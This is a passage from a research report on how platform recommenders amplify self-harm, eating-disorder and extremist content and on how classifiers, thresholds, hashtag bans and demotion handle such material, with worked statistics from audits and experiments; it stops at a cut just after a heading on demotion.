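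Labelling errors usually make amplification look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, 6 percent of posts in the ranked feed and 4 percent in the chronological feed were harmful. If a classifier catches 70 percent of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, it will flag 0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × 94 = 13.6 percent of the ranked feed and 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 96 = 12.4 percent of the chronological one. Both shares are too high, but their ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.1. This calculation assumes that the classifier has the same error rates in both feeds. If one feed contains more news reports about suicide, and the classifier tends to flag those, the measured amplification could be too high or too low.

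### AI agents as audit accounts

Most sock puppets follow a fixed script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues tried to make them behave less mechanically. They wrote 14 personas based on American census and polling data, with traits such as age, home city and political outlook, and gave each persona to 80 accounts on X. A language model, GPT-4o, read every post in character and decided whether to like it, follow the author, open the replies or ignore it. From 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, to 28 November, the 1,120 accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. The accounts spent half their sessions in the For You feed and half in the chronological Following feed.

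The researchers divide a given kind of post's share of the For You feed by its share of the Following feed, then subtract one, so the ratio of 1.5 in the opening example becomes +50 percent. The percentage points below are calculated from their figures.

| Kind of post | Share of Following | Change in For You | In percentage points | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
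| Toxic (abusive language) | 3.9% | +39.2% | +1.5 | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +4.5 | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +3.5 | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +5.4 | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −0.4 | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero. Of the kinds of posts that increased, toxic posts, most of them presumably lawful, rose the most in relative terms but the least in number. The increase also varied widely around the 39 percent average. Left-leaning accounts saw a rise twice as large, and right-leaning accounts saw no clear change.

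The recommender also influenced the baseline, the Following feed. Before the test, each agent chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, and it could follow more people while browsing For You. The Following feed therefore included some of what X had recommended, so the measured amplification is probably too low. As in the audit by Milli and colleagues, the ranked feed included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Other features of the design could have biased the results in either direction: the instructions told the agents to react to at least one post in five, GPT-4o may not respond to abuse as a person would, and all the accounts were new.

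Morosini and colleagues also changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. On average this made almost no difference, but the effects varied between personas by more than chance would explain. Of 252 effects, 26 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, when about 13 would be expected by chance. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that these details make no difference on X.

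### What campaign groups' tests measure

Campaign groups run test accounts too, usually with a simpler design. *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported on recommendations to an account registered to a 13-year-old American girl. The group's researchers searched YouTube for 20 phrases linked to eating disorders, such as "ED inspo", and picked 100 videos they judged harmful from the top results. In July and August 2024 they opened each video on the account and recorded the first ten recommendations beside it. At least two researchers agreed on every label. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 344 were for videos they judged to break YouTube's rules on eating disorders, and 638 concerned either eating disorders or weight loss.

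These figures describe what a girl would find beside a harmful video she was already watching. A third is a bad result, particularly for videos that YouTube says it forbids. But a related-videos panel is supposed to show similar videos, and the test had no comparison set, such as 100 cooking videos or 100 videos about recovery. It therefore can't show what a 13-year-old would be recommended in general, or how much harmful exposure the recommender added.

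The researchers also cleared the viewing history after each video. This kept the 100 tests separate, but it limited each one to a single step of recommendations. The group calls the result a "rabbit hole", but testing that would require following the recommendations for several steps to see whether they got worse.

When the Center for Countering Digital Hate repeated the test with an Irish account, it opened ten harmful videos and found that 33 of 100 recommendations were harmful, close to the American figure. The match gives some reassurance, but less than 100 separate recommendations would, because there were only ten starting videos and the ten recommendations beside each one tend to resemble each other.

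The Australian group Reset.Tech set up accounts for invented 16-year-olds and "primed" them by first having them show an interest in pro-eating-disorder content. *Not Just Algorithms* reports that such content then made up none of the recommendations on TikTok, 23 percent on Instagram and 67 percent on X. The gap is too wide to dismiss and suggests that what a primed account receives depends on the platform's choices. But the percentages also depend on how the researchers primed the accounts. Following five accounts devoted to extreme thinness would almost guarantee a high figure on X, but might do little on TikTok, where viewing time matters more. The zero for TikTok is also hard to reconcile with the many dieting and eating-disorder videos that other researchers found in the feeds of people with eating disorders. Priming the accounts differently might have produced similar recommendations.

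Reset.Tech's summary gives percentages without the number of posts, so the precision of the 67 percent figure is also unclear. If it came from 30 posts, the plausible range would be about 49 to 81 percent. With 300 posts, it would be about 61 to 72 percent.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, published *Amplifying Antisemitism* in May 2026. ISD's *Recommender Systems and Algorithms* page describes it in one line as a report on how TikTok and Rumble expose British minors to antisemitic content. Despite the title, that description mentions only exposure, which is not the same as amplification.

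### Recording what real people see

Researchers can observe real users' behaviour instead of simulating it. Some volunteers install a browser extension that records what a site shows them, and others donate a copy of their viewing history. But volunteers may differ from other users, and extensions generally run on computers, while much viewing takes place in phone apps. A donated history may also list only what the person watched, not the recommendations they passed over.

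Observing feeds can show which accounts gain visibility, but doesn't by itself explain why. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds of the 806 Twitter users from the audit by Milli and colleagues to see which accounts gained visibility. Right-leaning accounts gained most from the ranked feed, whatever the participant's own politics. Elon Musk's account reached 94 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. But the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk replied to or reposted the account, and whether it was verified.

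This explains why those accounts gained, but it doesn't reduce how much people saw of them. The distinction is easy to miss with harmful content. If ranking favours posts that make people angry, researchers who adjust for anger when measuring the amplification of hateful posts remove the effect they set out to measure.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Researchers can establish cause by assigning people to feeds at random. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They didn't need X's help, because in 2023 users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed themselves. That summer, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the experiment tested both switching the ranking on and switching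 it off.

Switching the ranking on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, such as inflation and immigration, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president unfavourably. It didn't change party loyalty or hostility between the parties. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The group that had it switched off was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

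Some participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed had 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. People who switched to it started following conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds, where posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the ranking doesn't undo those follows, which may be why it changed so little. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may instead differ in ways the survey didn't capture.

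The X result helps explain older experiments. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. The X experiment suggests that removing the ranking for a while doesn't undo what it has already done, a narrower conclusion than the one many readers drew, that ranking has little political influence. The platforms and years differ, so the X experiment can't prove that this happened at Meta.

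None of these outcomes is harmful content as this report uses the term, but the asymmetry matters for measuring such content. If years of recommendations have led a person to follow many diet accounts, the chronological feed will be full of diet posts too, and the ratio between the feeds may be close to 1. A university could probably approve an experiment that switches off the ranking for people with eating disorders, but for ethical reasons it would have more trouble approving one that switches the ranking on, which would be more informative.

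A company can run much larger tests on its own users. Efstratiou and colleagues describe one in which Twitter's staff and outside academics randomised about two million accounts. The ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. No outsider could match that sample or the completeness of the records. But the company decides which tests to run and which to publish. YouTube announced that changes in 2019 had halved viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation from recommendations. Without the level before the change, readers can't tell how much remains.

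### The recommender or the viewer's own demand

Researchers have disagreed since about 2019 over whether YouTube leads people to extreme videos or people go looking for them. Early audits supported the view that YouTube leads them there. A 2020 audit led by Manoel Horta Ribeiro traced paths through YouTube's recommendations from milder channels to the far right. Researchers later built bots that clicked whatever YouTube suggested, and the bots drifted towards more partisan material.

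Studies of real viewing suggested otherwise. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found little evidence that YouTube drives people towards radical political content. Those records showed what people watched but not what YouTube had recommended. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record both for 1,181 American adults in the second half of 2020. They used lists by academics and monitoring groups to identify "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and "extremist" ones, such as those of white supremacists.

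Chen and colleagues also defined rabbit holes in a way they could count, using four conditions applied one after another.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
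| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 met all four conditions. About half of the views of alternative and extremist channels came from links outside YouTube. People who watched a lot of this material had tended to express strong hostility towards women or resentment of Black Americans in a survey two years earlier, so their viewing in 2020 is unlikely to have created those attitudes.

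These data also help interpret the campaign groups' tests. When someone was watching an extremist channel, 41 percent of the recommendations beside the video led to other extremist channels, yet such channels accounted for 0.5 percent of all views. A high share of harmful recommendations beside harmful videos is therefore compatible with very little exposure across the platform.

The last two conditions treat a subscription as proof that the person already wanted the content. This is doubtful because the ranked feed in the X experiment changed whom people followed. Someone who subscribed to a channel in 2018 after YouTube recommended it would count in 2020 as already wanting its content. Chen and colleagues accept that vulnerable people may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its system in 2019, and they call their count a lower bound.

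### Counterfactual bots and the amplification paradox

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined bots that follow recommendations with records of real viewing, because neither alone shows what a particular person would have watched without the recommender. For each of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the person's viewing history. One bot then continued with the videos the person had actually watched, another always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, a third picked from the sidebar at random and a fourth picked from the home page. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of the videos watched by each of the last three bots from the partisanship of the videos the person watched, and called the difference the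 person's preference.

Under all three rules, real viewers went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given them, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the home page, and longer still for bots with longer histories.

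This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's suggestions in 2021 and 2022 pulled most people steadily towards extreme content. It is a weaker measure of how much harmful exposure the recommender adds, because the "real" path came from people who used YouTube with recommendations switched on, and they had probably accepted some of those recommendations. The experiment compares choosing among suggestions, searches and links with giving up choice altogether.

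In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) suggest how the bot audits and the viewing records could both be right. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, with the extreme topics appealing to few people. At each step, a collaborative-filtering recommender offered each user 20 items. When users picked at random, as a bot with no preferences would, extreme items made up a growing share of the suggestions. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, most ignored the extreme items, and the recommender offered fewer of them.

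Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measure amplification against a person's own taste. Suppose a quarter of what someone would choose from the entire catalogue is on one topic. If half of what they consume through the recommender is on that topic, the recommender amplifies it for them. By this measure, the simulated recommender amplified neither extreme. Nothing in the model depends on politics, so a niche hobby such as Japanese carpentry would behave in the same way. The researchers present the simulation as proof that such an explanation is possible, not as a description of YouTube. Horta Ribeiro had led the 2020 audit and co-authored the counterfactual-bot experiment, so the change of emphasis came partly from within the group that had raised the alarm.

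There are two reasons not to extend the conclusion to self-harm or eating disorders. The first is that in the simulation a person looks over 20 suggestions and picks one, so unwanted suggestions have no effect, whereas TikTok plays the next video before the person has chosen anything, and by the time they skip it they have seen it. An account that only scrolls therefore imitates a TikTok user fairly well, even though it is a poor imitation of someone choosing from YouTube's sidebar.

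The second is that taste is a questionable baseline for people whose wants conflict. The woman in recovery pressed "not interested" but then clicked through to the accounts. Her clicks would have counted as high demand for weight-loss videos, so a feed full of such videos would not count as amplified. Evidence that demand drives exposure shows that changing the recommender might not reduce a committed extremist's viewing by much, but it doesn't show that a platform does no harm by meeting the demand of someone who is ill.

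### How an average can hide the people most exposed

In the YouTube data from 2020, about seven of the 1,181 participants (0.6 percent) accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. The average exposure across all participants was tiny, and almost nobody who had any exposure was close to that average.

Average exposure to harmful posts can fall even when ranking greatly increases exposure for a few people. Suppose each of 1,000 people sees 100 posts a day. For 990 of them, ranking cuts the number of harmful posts from 2 to 1. For the other 10, who have lingered on such posts before, ranking raises the number from 10 to 60. The average across all 1,000 people falls from 2.08 to 1.59 harmful posts a day.

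| | Harmful posts without ranking | With ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 people | 1,980 | 990 | 0.5 |
| 10 people | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| Everyone | 2,080 | 1,590 | 0.76 |

A company could truthfully announce that its ranking reduces harmful exposure by 24 percent even if ten people were seeing one harmful post after another. The announcement would be equally true if ranking had cut everyone's exposure by 24 percent. Distinguishing the two cases requires a breakdown of exposure by person.

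Outside researchers have difficulty finding the most heavily exposed users. A random sample of 1,000 volunteers would contain about ten of them at best, and people in distress may be less likely to volunteer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled heavy viewers from a panel of 87,988 people and still had only 17 histories in their most extreme group. Researchers can also recruit people with a particular diagnosis, as the Melbourne researchers did for eating disorders on TikTok. A platform can find these users directly by ranking all its users by exposure and looking at the top tenth of a percent.

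A small percentage can also represent many people. In Chen and colleagues' study, 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel through the strict rabbit-hole sequence. Applied to the roughly 250 million YouTube users in the United States, that rate would mean about 2.5 million people, but the estimate rests on about a dozen participants and could easily be off by half.

### What published code leaves hidden

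Researchers who read a recommender's code don't need to find the right users, because the code contains the rules for everyone. Hardly anyone has been able to read it, though. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, which found that researchers had inspected source code in only one, an audit of news apps. When Bekavac and Mayer examined the code X released in 2025, they found 13 places where running code depends on something X had not published.

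| Missing from the release | What outsiders therefore can't tell |
|---|---|
| The Navi ranking model | How it scores posts |
| The alternative Phoenix model | Whether and how it ranks |
| Services that supply interest-similarity scores | How shared interests affect ranking |
| Settings and data for the author reputation score | How reputation affects ranking |
| Grok's instructions and the program that stores its labels | How a post gets a label |
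| Definitions of Grok's labels | What counts as "spam", "slop" or left-leaning |
| Identifiers of Grok's topic categories | Which topic a score refers to |
| The source of the "evergreen" list | Why some posts get extra routes to viewers |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | Which old videos X can still retrieve |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How accounts obtain them |
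| The product behind the video carousel | How X filters and ranks those videos |
| Live values of 30 ranking weights | Which reactions X rewards |
| Live on/off switches | Which components run at all |

Some of these omissions are understandable, since publishing the exact rules for what counts as spam would help spammers evade them. But the missing parts determine which posts X removes and how it orders the rest, so they include most of what someone studying harmful content would want to know.

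The release also contained old code that could mislead a reader. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings that looked like further gaps but belonged to unused components from 2023. Without checking whether each piece of code was still in use, they would have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned. Among other things, they ask X to mark which parts are live and to publish new versions as the running service changes. Their list doesn't apply to the separate 2026 code, for which X has published the weights.

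Even complete code wouldn't be enough to calculate amplification. The formula determines how X would score a post for a given viewer, but exposure also depends on what people posted that day and what each viewer had done before. An auditor therefore needs records of what X served. X may be able to produce them, because the 2025 code includes a label for posts' political leaning. When a logging switch is on, the system uses the label to count how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed each viewer. The switch is off by default, and according to a comment in the code, the label has no effect on recommendations. A similar count for self-harm or eating disorder posts would show how many of them real viewers were served, which auditors can only estimate with test accounts.

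### A checklist for an amplification figure

1. What is the baseline? A figure without one is a prevalence, however large it is.
2. Could earlier recommendations have influenced the baseline, through the accounts people follow or the channels they subscribe to? If so, the figure is probably too low.
3. Does the comparison change only the ranking, or also the pool of posts that the system can draw on?
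4. Does "harmful" mean illegal, against the platform's rules, or lawful but hurtful? Who applied the definition, and how often did a second judge agree?
5. Is the increase a ratio, a difference in percentage points or a number of items per day? A rise of 80 percent from a very low level may be one extra post a week.
6. What had the account searched for, followed or watched before the count began? For a primed account, look for the same count from an unprimed one.
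7. Did the count cover a feed, search results or the panel beside a video that the researchers had already judged harmful?
8. How many separate people, accounts or starting videos lie behind the total? A thousand recommendations from ten videos are a small sample.
9. How much did the most exposed 1 percent see, and did the sample include enough of them to say?
10. When did the test take place, and has the platform changed its system since? If the company ran the test, could it have withheld an unwelcome result?

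## Deciding what counts as harmful, and the cost of blanket removal

When a platform mislabels a video, it can remove someone's description of their recovery or leave up instructions for suicide, whereas a wrong label in an audit distorts a percentage. Platforms use classifiers to label videos in bulk. Someone writes a definition of harmful content, and people use it to label examples. Engineers then train or prompt a classifier and choose the score above which the platform acts, and people check a sample of the results.

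### Writing the definition and labelling examples

A good definition leads two people working independently to label the same video the same way. For children, Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, according to Ofcom's *Online Content* (2024). Instructions are fairly easy to recognise, but promotion is harder because it may lie in a song or a flattering camera angle. Jamie and colleagues gave the language model in their TikTok audit more detailed definitions, specifying, for instance, that self-diagnosis included misleading symptom checklists presented as definitive.

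How broadly a study defines harm affects how many videos it counts as harmful. Zhou and colleagues searched Douyin and Kwai for videos that feature or target teenagers and carry a foreseeable risk of distress, misguided behaviour or distorted values. They divided these harms into nine categories based on Chinese regulations. The category for child sexual exploitation ranges from explicit nudity to provocative dancing. Another covers odd but physically safe challenges that few platforms elsewhere would consider removing, such as filtering bubble tea through socks.

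Three people tried the categories on 200 videos, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for hard cases. Cutting oneself on purpose counts as self-injury, for example, while a dangerous motorcycle stunt counts as risk-taking because injury isn't the aim. The labellers met every week, and their agreement was above 0.90 out of 1. That is very high, but it shows only that they applied the rules alike, since people trained on the same rules can all make the same mistake.

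Agreement was lower for *MetaHarm* (2025), a collection of 19,422 labelled YouTube videos. Its experts, ten students of communication and digital media, agreed on whether a video was harmful about 88 percent of the time, so no classifier could match all of their judgements.

Grading severity can help, because a platform can then respond differently to each grade. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation tool for language models, has a self-harm scale that runs from official statistics and educational material, through fictional depictions without gore and content that mocks survivors, to detailed instructions for suicide.

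### Prompting a model or training one

Engineers can prompt a general-purpose language model, giving it the definition and asking it to judge each video, or they can train a model on labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues tried both, using 3,510 labelled videos, half of them harmful.

| Model | Harmful videos caught | Harmless videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 17% | 8.6% |
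| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 31% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, prompted with 128 examples | 76% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 92% | 3.4% |

The trained model is small, but it had learned how these labellers judged videos. The prompted models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. Performance also depends on the material. GPT-4 Turbo classified only 54 percent of the Chinese videos correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024), the same model classified 83.7 percent of videos correctly and did better than paid crowdworkers.

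A test set in which half the videos are harmful makes a classifier look more reliable than it will be in an ordinary feed. In the test, 96 percent of the videos that the trained model flagged were harmful. Zhou and colleagues report that 6.11 percent of videos in the feeds were harmful, but this is the share the model flagged. If the model caught 92 percent of harmful videos and wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of harmless ones, as it did in the test, the true share *p* would satisfy 0.92*p* + 0.034(1 − *p*) = 0.061, which makes *p* about 3 percent. More than half of the flagged videos would then have been harmless. This correction is rough, because the 3.4 percent rate comes from about six mistakes among some 175 harmless test videos, but the reported 6.11 percent could easily be twice the true share.

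### Ten thousand videos

When a classifier is used to detect something rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as with the detector of suicidal searches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 90 harmful videos and 495 harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged videos are harmful, even though the classifier labels about 95 percent of all the videos correctly.

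Engineers can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the platform acts. The middle row below shows the classifier just described, and the other two are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Harmful videos caught | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
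| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged video. If the platform removes all 585 videos, 495 people lose a harmless video and nobody can find those videos any more. With a milder response, such as demotion, the 495 videos reach fewer people but stay available to followers and to anyone who searches for them. The platform can also reverse a demotion before much damage is done.

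To compare the two responses, suppose that wrongly removing a harmless video counts as a loss of 1, and that removing a harmful one counts as a gain of 4 if the harm is moderate and 100 if the danger is grave. Suppose also that the milder response prevents 80 percent of the harm and does 20 percent as much damage to harmless videos as removal does.

| Response to the 585 flagged videos | Moderate harm | Grave danger |
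|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 90 × 4 − 495 = −135 | 90 × 100 − 495 = 8,505 |
| Use the milder response | 0.8 × 360 − 0.2 × 495 = 189 | 0.8 × 9,000 − 0.2 × 495 = 7,101 |

With these numbers, removing moderately harmful videos does more damage than leaving everything alone, while the milder response does some good. When the danger is grave, removal is better even though most of the flags are wrong. The values are invented and people will disagree about them, but any platform that sets a threshold has made this kind of judgement, even if it hasn't written it down.

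The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of video is high. Suppose 400 of the harmless videos are about recovery from self-harm, and the classifier flags half of them because they use the same words as the harmful ones. It also flags 295 of the 9,500 harmless videos on other subjects. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but removing every flagged video would remove half of the recovery videos and only about 3 percent of the other harmless ones.

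Checking a sample would reveal this if reviewers recorded what each wrongly flagged video was about. Missed videos are much harder to find. The 9,415 videos that the classifier didn't flag include 10 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Reviewers would find more by checking videos just below the threshold and those users have reported, though neither gives an unbiased estimate of the total.

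### The same post can help and harm

Checking even a perfect sample of posts requires a correct answer for each one, and some posts have no answer that is correct for every viewer. In Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson's interviews with adults in Britain, a participant called Taylor described a self-harm forum where advice on covering scars helped some people keep a job or go home for Christmas. Taylor could imagine a parent reading the same posts and seeing "an entire forum of people encouraging other people to self-harm". Another participant found that supporting others on such forums had helped their own recovery.

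The 31 people aged 13 to 21 interviewed for Ofcom's *Online Content* were similarly divided. Some said that posts about self-harm had made them feel less alone, or had given them words for what they felt. The interviewees mostly approved of information about cleaning wounds and avoiding infection, though some thought it told younger children too much. One 16-year-old had learned of a way to self-harm from a TikTok video. The interviewees often judged a post by whether its author meant well, but Ofcom points out that a well-meant post can still do harm.

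Posts labelled as eating disorder recovery can contain both helpful and potentially harmful material. The young women interviewed by Parnell and colleagues found it helpful to see people with eating disorders living full lives, but not to see their daily meals or before-and-after pictures, even when the pictures showed weight gain. *Blurring the Boundaries* examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags. Half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts or talk that romanticized starvation, and 58 percent contained clearly recovery-oriented material, so at least 8 percent contained both.

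In the same study, 42 people with eating disorders each received an average of 139 videos with recovery tags and 39 with tags that promote eating disorders over a month. If half of the recovery videos also had harmful elements, as in the sample of posts, hiding the whole topic would remove about 109 videos with such elements and 70 without for each person. Removing those 70 would be a real loss, though a smaller one than the number of recovery tags suggests. The researchers found no link between how many recovery videos people received and how ill they were, but the group was so small that they could have detected only a fairly strong link.

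### Harm from many harmless videos

The harm that Cristiana Firullo described is hard for a classifier to catch because it comes from a series of videos that are each acceptable. Ashley, one of the adults in the British interviews, had recovered from an eating disorder and set up a separate TikTok account for fitness. After Ashley searched for recipes and meal preparation, the recommended feed almost immediately filled with what Ashley called "disguised eating disorder content". Other interviewees described meal diaries and exercise routines that gradually made them more critical of their own bodies.

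Suppose a platform removes videos that a classifier gives a harm score of 0.5 or higher, and someone sees thirty diet videos in an evening, each with a score of 0.1. None would be removed. A threshold of 0.1 would catch them, but it would also remove diet videos for people who see one a week and come to no harm. The problem is how many such videos one person sees, which a label on a single video can't record. The platform needs something like a limit on repetition, and it can still use the classifier to identify which videos to count.

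### Slang, dialect and less familiar languages

A classifier also has to account for what people mean, because harmful messages may contain no suspicious words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send it to a 13-year-old as a step towards abuse, while an older brother might send it about a surprise present.

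*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models on moderating text and found that they miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones. General-purpose models wrongly flagged 33 percent of harmless items on average, including a remark that someone made about themselves. At that rate, the 10,000 videos would produce about 3,260 false alarms. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. One small general-purpose model let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Several of the models are small and no longer new, so these rates don't show how well the best current models perform.

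Sabadin and colleagues compared five openly available systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual safety models, with native speakers in 11 languages. The test cases included pairs in which the same word is hateful in one sentence and harmless in another. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages had widened.

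Counting only false alarms can hide this, because a system that recognises almost nothing in a language seldom flags its speakers by mistake. Two of the three researchers work for a company in this business, and the study covered hate speech, not self-harm. But there's little reason to expect a model that is poor at detecting insults in Arabic to do well with hints about suicide.

The meanings of images and sounds also change. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that use certain animals or sounds as signals, so the picture, caption and music each look innocent when a classifier analyses them separately. A classifier trained on last year's examples may miss this year's signals, so someone who knows the community has to keep labelling new ones.

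### Banned hashtags and words

Banning a word doesn't require a classifier, which is probably why platforms tried it early. Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from pro-eating-disorder communities and the altered spellings people used after the bans. Another early study, *Beyond the hashtag*, found that many people didn't need new spellings because they posted such material without hashtags. Researchers and platforms had focused on hashtags, so they had a limited picture of how the material spread.

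The same thing happened on TikTok in 2025. After European regulators raised concerns, the company banned #SkinnyTok, a hashtag full of extreme weight-loss videos. Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reported that similar videos remained, and Marie Claire reported that a misspelt version of the tag quickly replaced it. In China, Zhou and colleagues found that 11 percent of the harmful videos used coded terms.

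Platforms can catch some misspellings by matching words that are nearly the same. *Blurring the Boundaries* used a similarity threshold of 95 percent, followed by a manual check to remove harmless words. But this doesn't help when people give an ordinary word a second meaning, and banning that word would affect everyone else who uses it.

A ban can even make harmful material easier to find. One of the British adults, called Morgan, learned the coded spellings from other members and said that knowing them "opens up a whole new thing", because the posts behind them seemed unregulated. People who search for a coded spelling find only others who use it, and miss the helpline that the plain word might have brought up.

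Bans also interfere with people's own filters. A 15-year-old told Ofcom's researchers that Tumblr lets users hide posts with tags they don't want to see, but that this fails when authors disguise the word. Some authors had started asking others to spell such words normally so that the filters would work. A platform that punishes the normal spelling pushes authors to disguise the word, and people trying to avoid the subject see more of it.

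None of these studies measures how many supportive posts the bans have removed or how many people stopped seeking help as a result, but the interviews suggest why such losses could matter. Several adults had turned to online groups because they couldn't get treatment. Some didn't want to filter out friends who posted about self-harm, and one feared that somebody they muted might die. They may have seen a distressing post as a chance to help.

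### When removal is justified

The case for removal is strongest when the material is illegal or could quickly lead to death or serious injury. A platform has no reason to consider whether a video of child sexual abuse benefits some viewers. Instructions for suicide or self-harm may give some people relief, as one of the British adults described, but six of the 30 said that instructions they found online had contributed to a suicide attempt, self-harm or disordered eating. The sample can't show how common this is, and people may be wrong about what caused their actions, but these accounts still deserve weight because the possible harm is so severe.

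Most of those six had gone looking for the instructions. Demoting the material in a feed does little for people who search for it, because they can still find it. Removal at least makes the search take longer, which may matter if the crisis passes in the meantime. The definition of harmful content can still exclude advice on treating wounds, so that people who have already hurt themselves can find help even when methods are removed.

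The Molly Rose Foundation, a campaign group, bases its case for stronger action partly on deaths among young people. Its report *Preventable Yet Pervasive* (2023) cites suicide-related internet use in 24 percent of suicides among people aged 10 to 19, or 43 deaths a year. These figures don't show that the internet use caused the deaths, or that a recommender had chosen the material, but they do suggest that failing to remove dangerous instructions could lead to deaths.

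Some evidence suggests that removal works. Older participants in Ofcom's research with young people remembered easily finding graphic pictures of self-harm on Google, Tumblr and Instagram as children, and thought that mainstream platforms had since become stricter. Zhou and colleagues report that harmful videos in their test feeds fell by more than 75 percent after a Chinese crackdown in 2025, although up to 96 percent of the harmful videos they tracked were still online a month after the researchers found them.

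When one company removes content from its platforms, the same kind of content can still appear on others. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of research, notes that many kinds of harmful post once common on Instagram and Facebook have moved to TikTok. The British adults found instructions that were probably illegal mostly on small sites that few people visit, where a large platform's classifier has no effect.

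## Limiting recommendation without removing the material

Removal is poorly suited to a recovery diary that helps one viewer and hurts another, or to a diet video that does harm only when it is the thirtieth someone watches in an evening. A platform can leave such videos up and change how it recommends them. The table lists ways to do this, from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | Effect | Where it fits |
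|---|---|---|
| Demotion | The item needs more predicted engagement to win a place | Doubtful labels and moderate harm |
| Repetition limit | One person gets fewer items on a topic | Items that are harmless singly and harmful in quantity |
| Exclusion from recommendation | Only followers and people who search get the item | Items that nobody should meet unasked |
| Stricter defaults for minors | Young accounts get several limits without choosing them | Material that adults can handle better |
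| Blocking a search | Nobody can find anything with that query | Terms with almost no other use |

### Demotion

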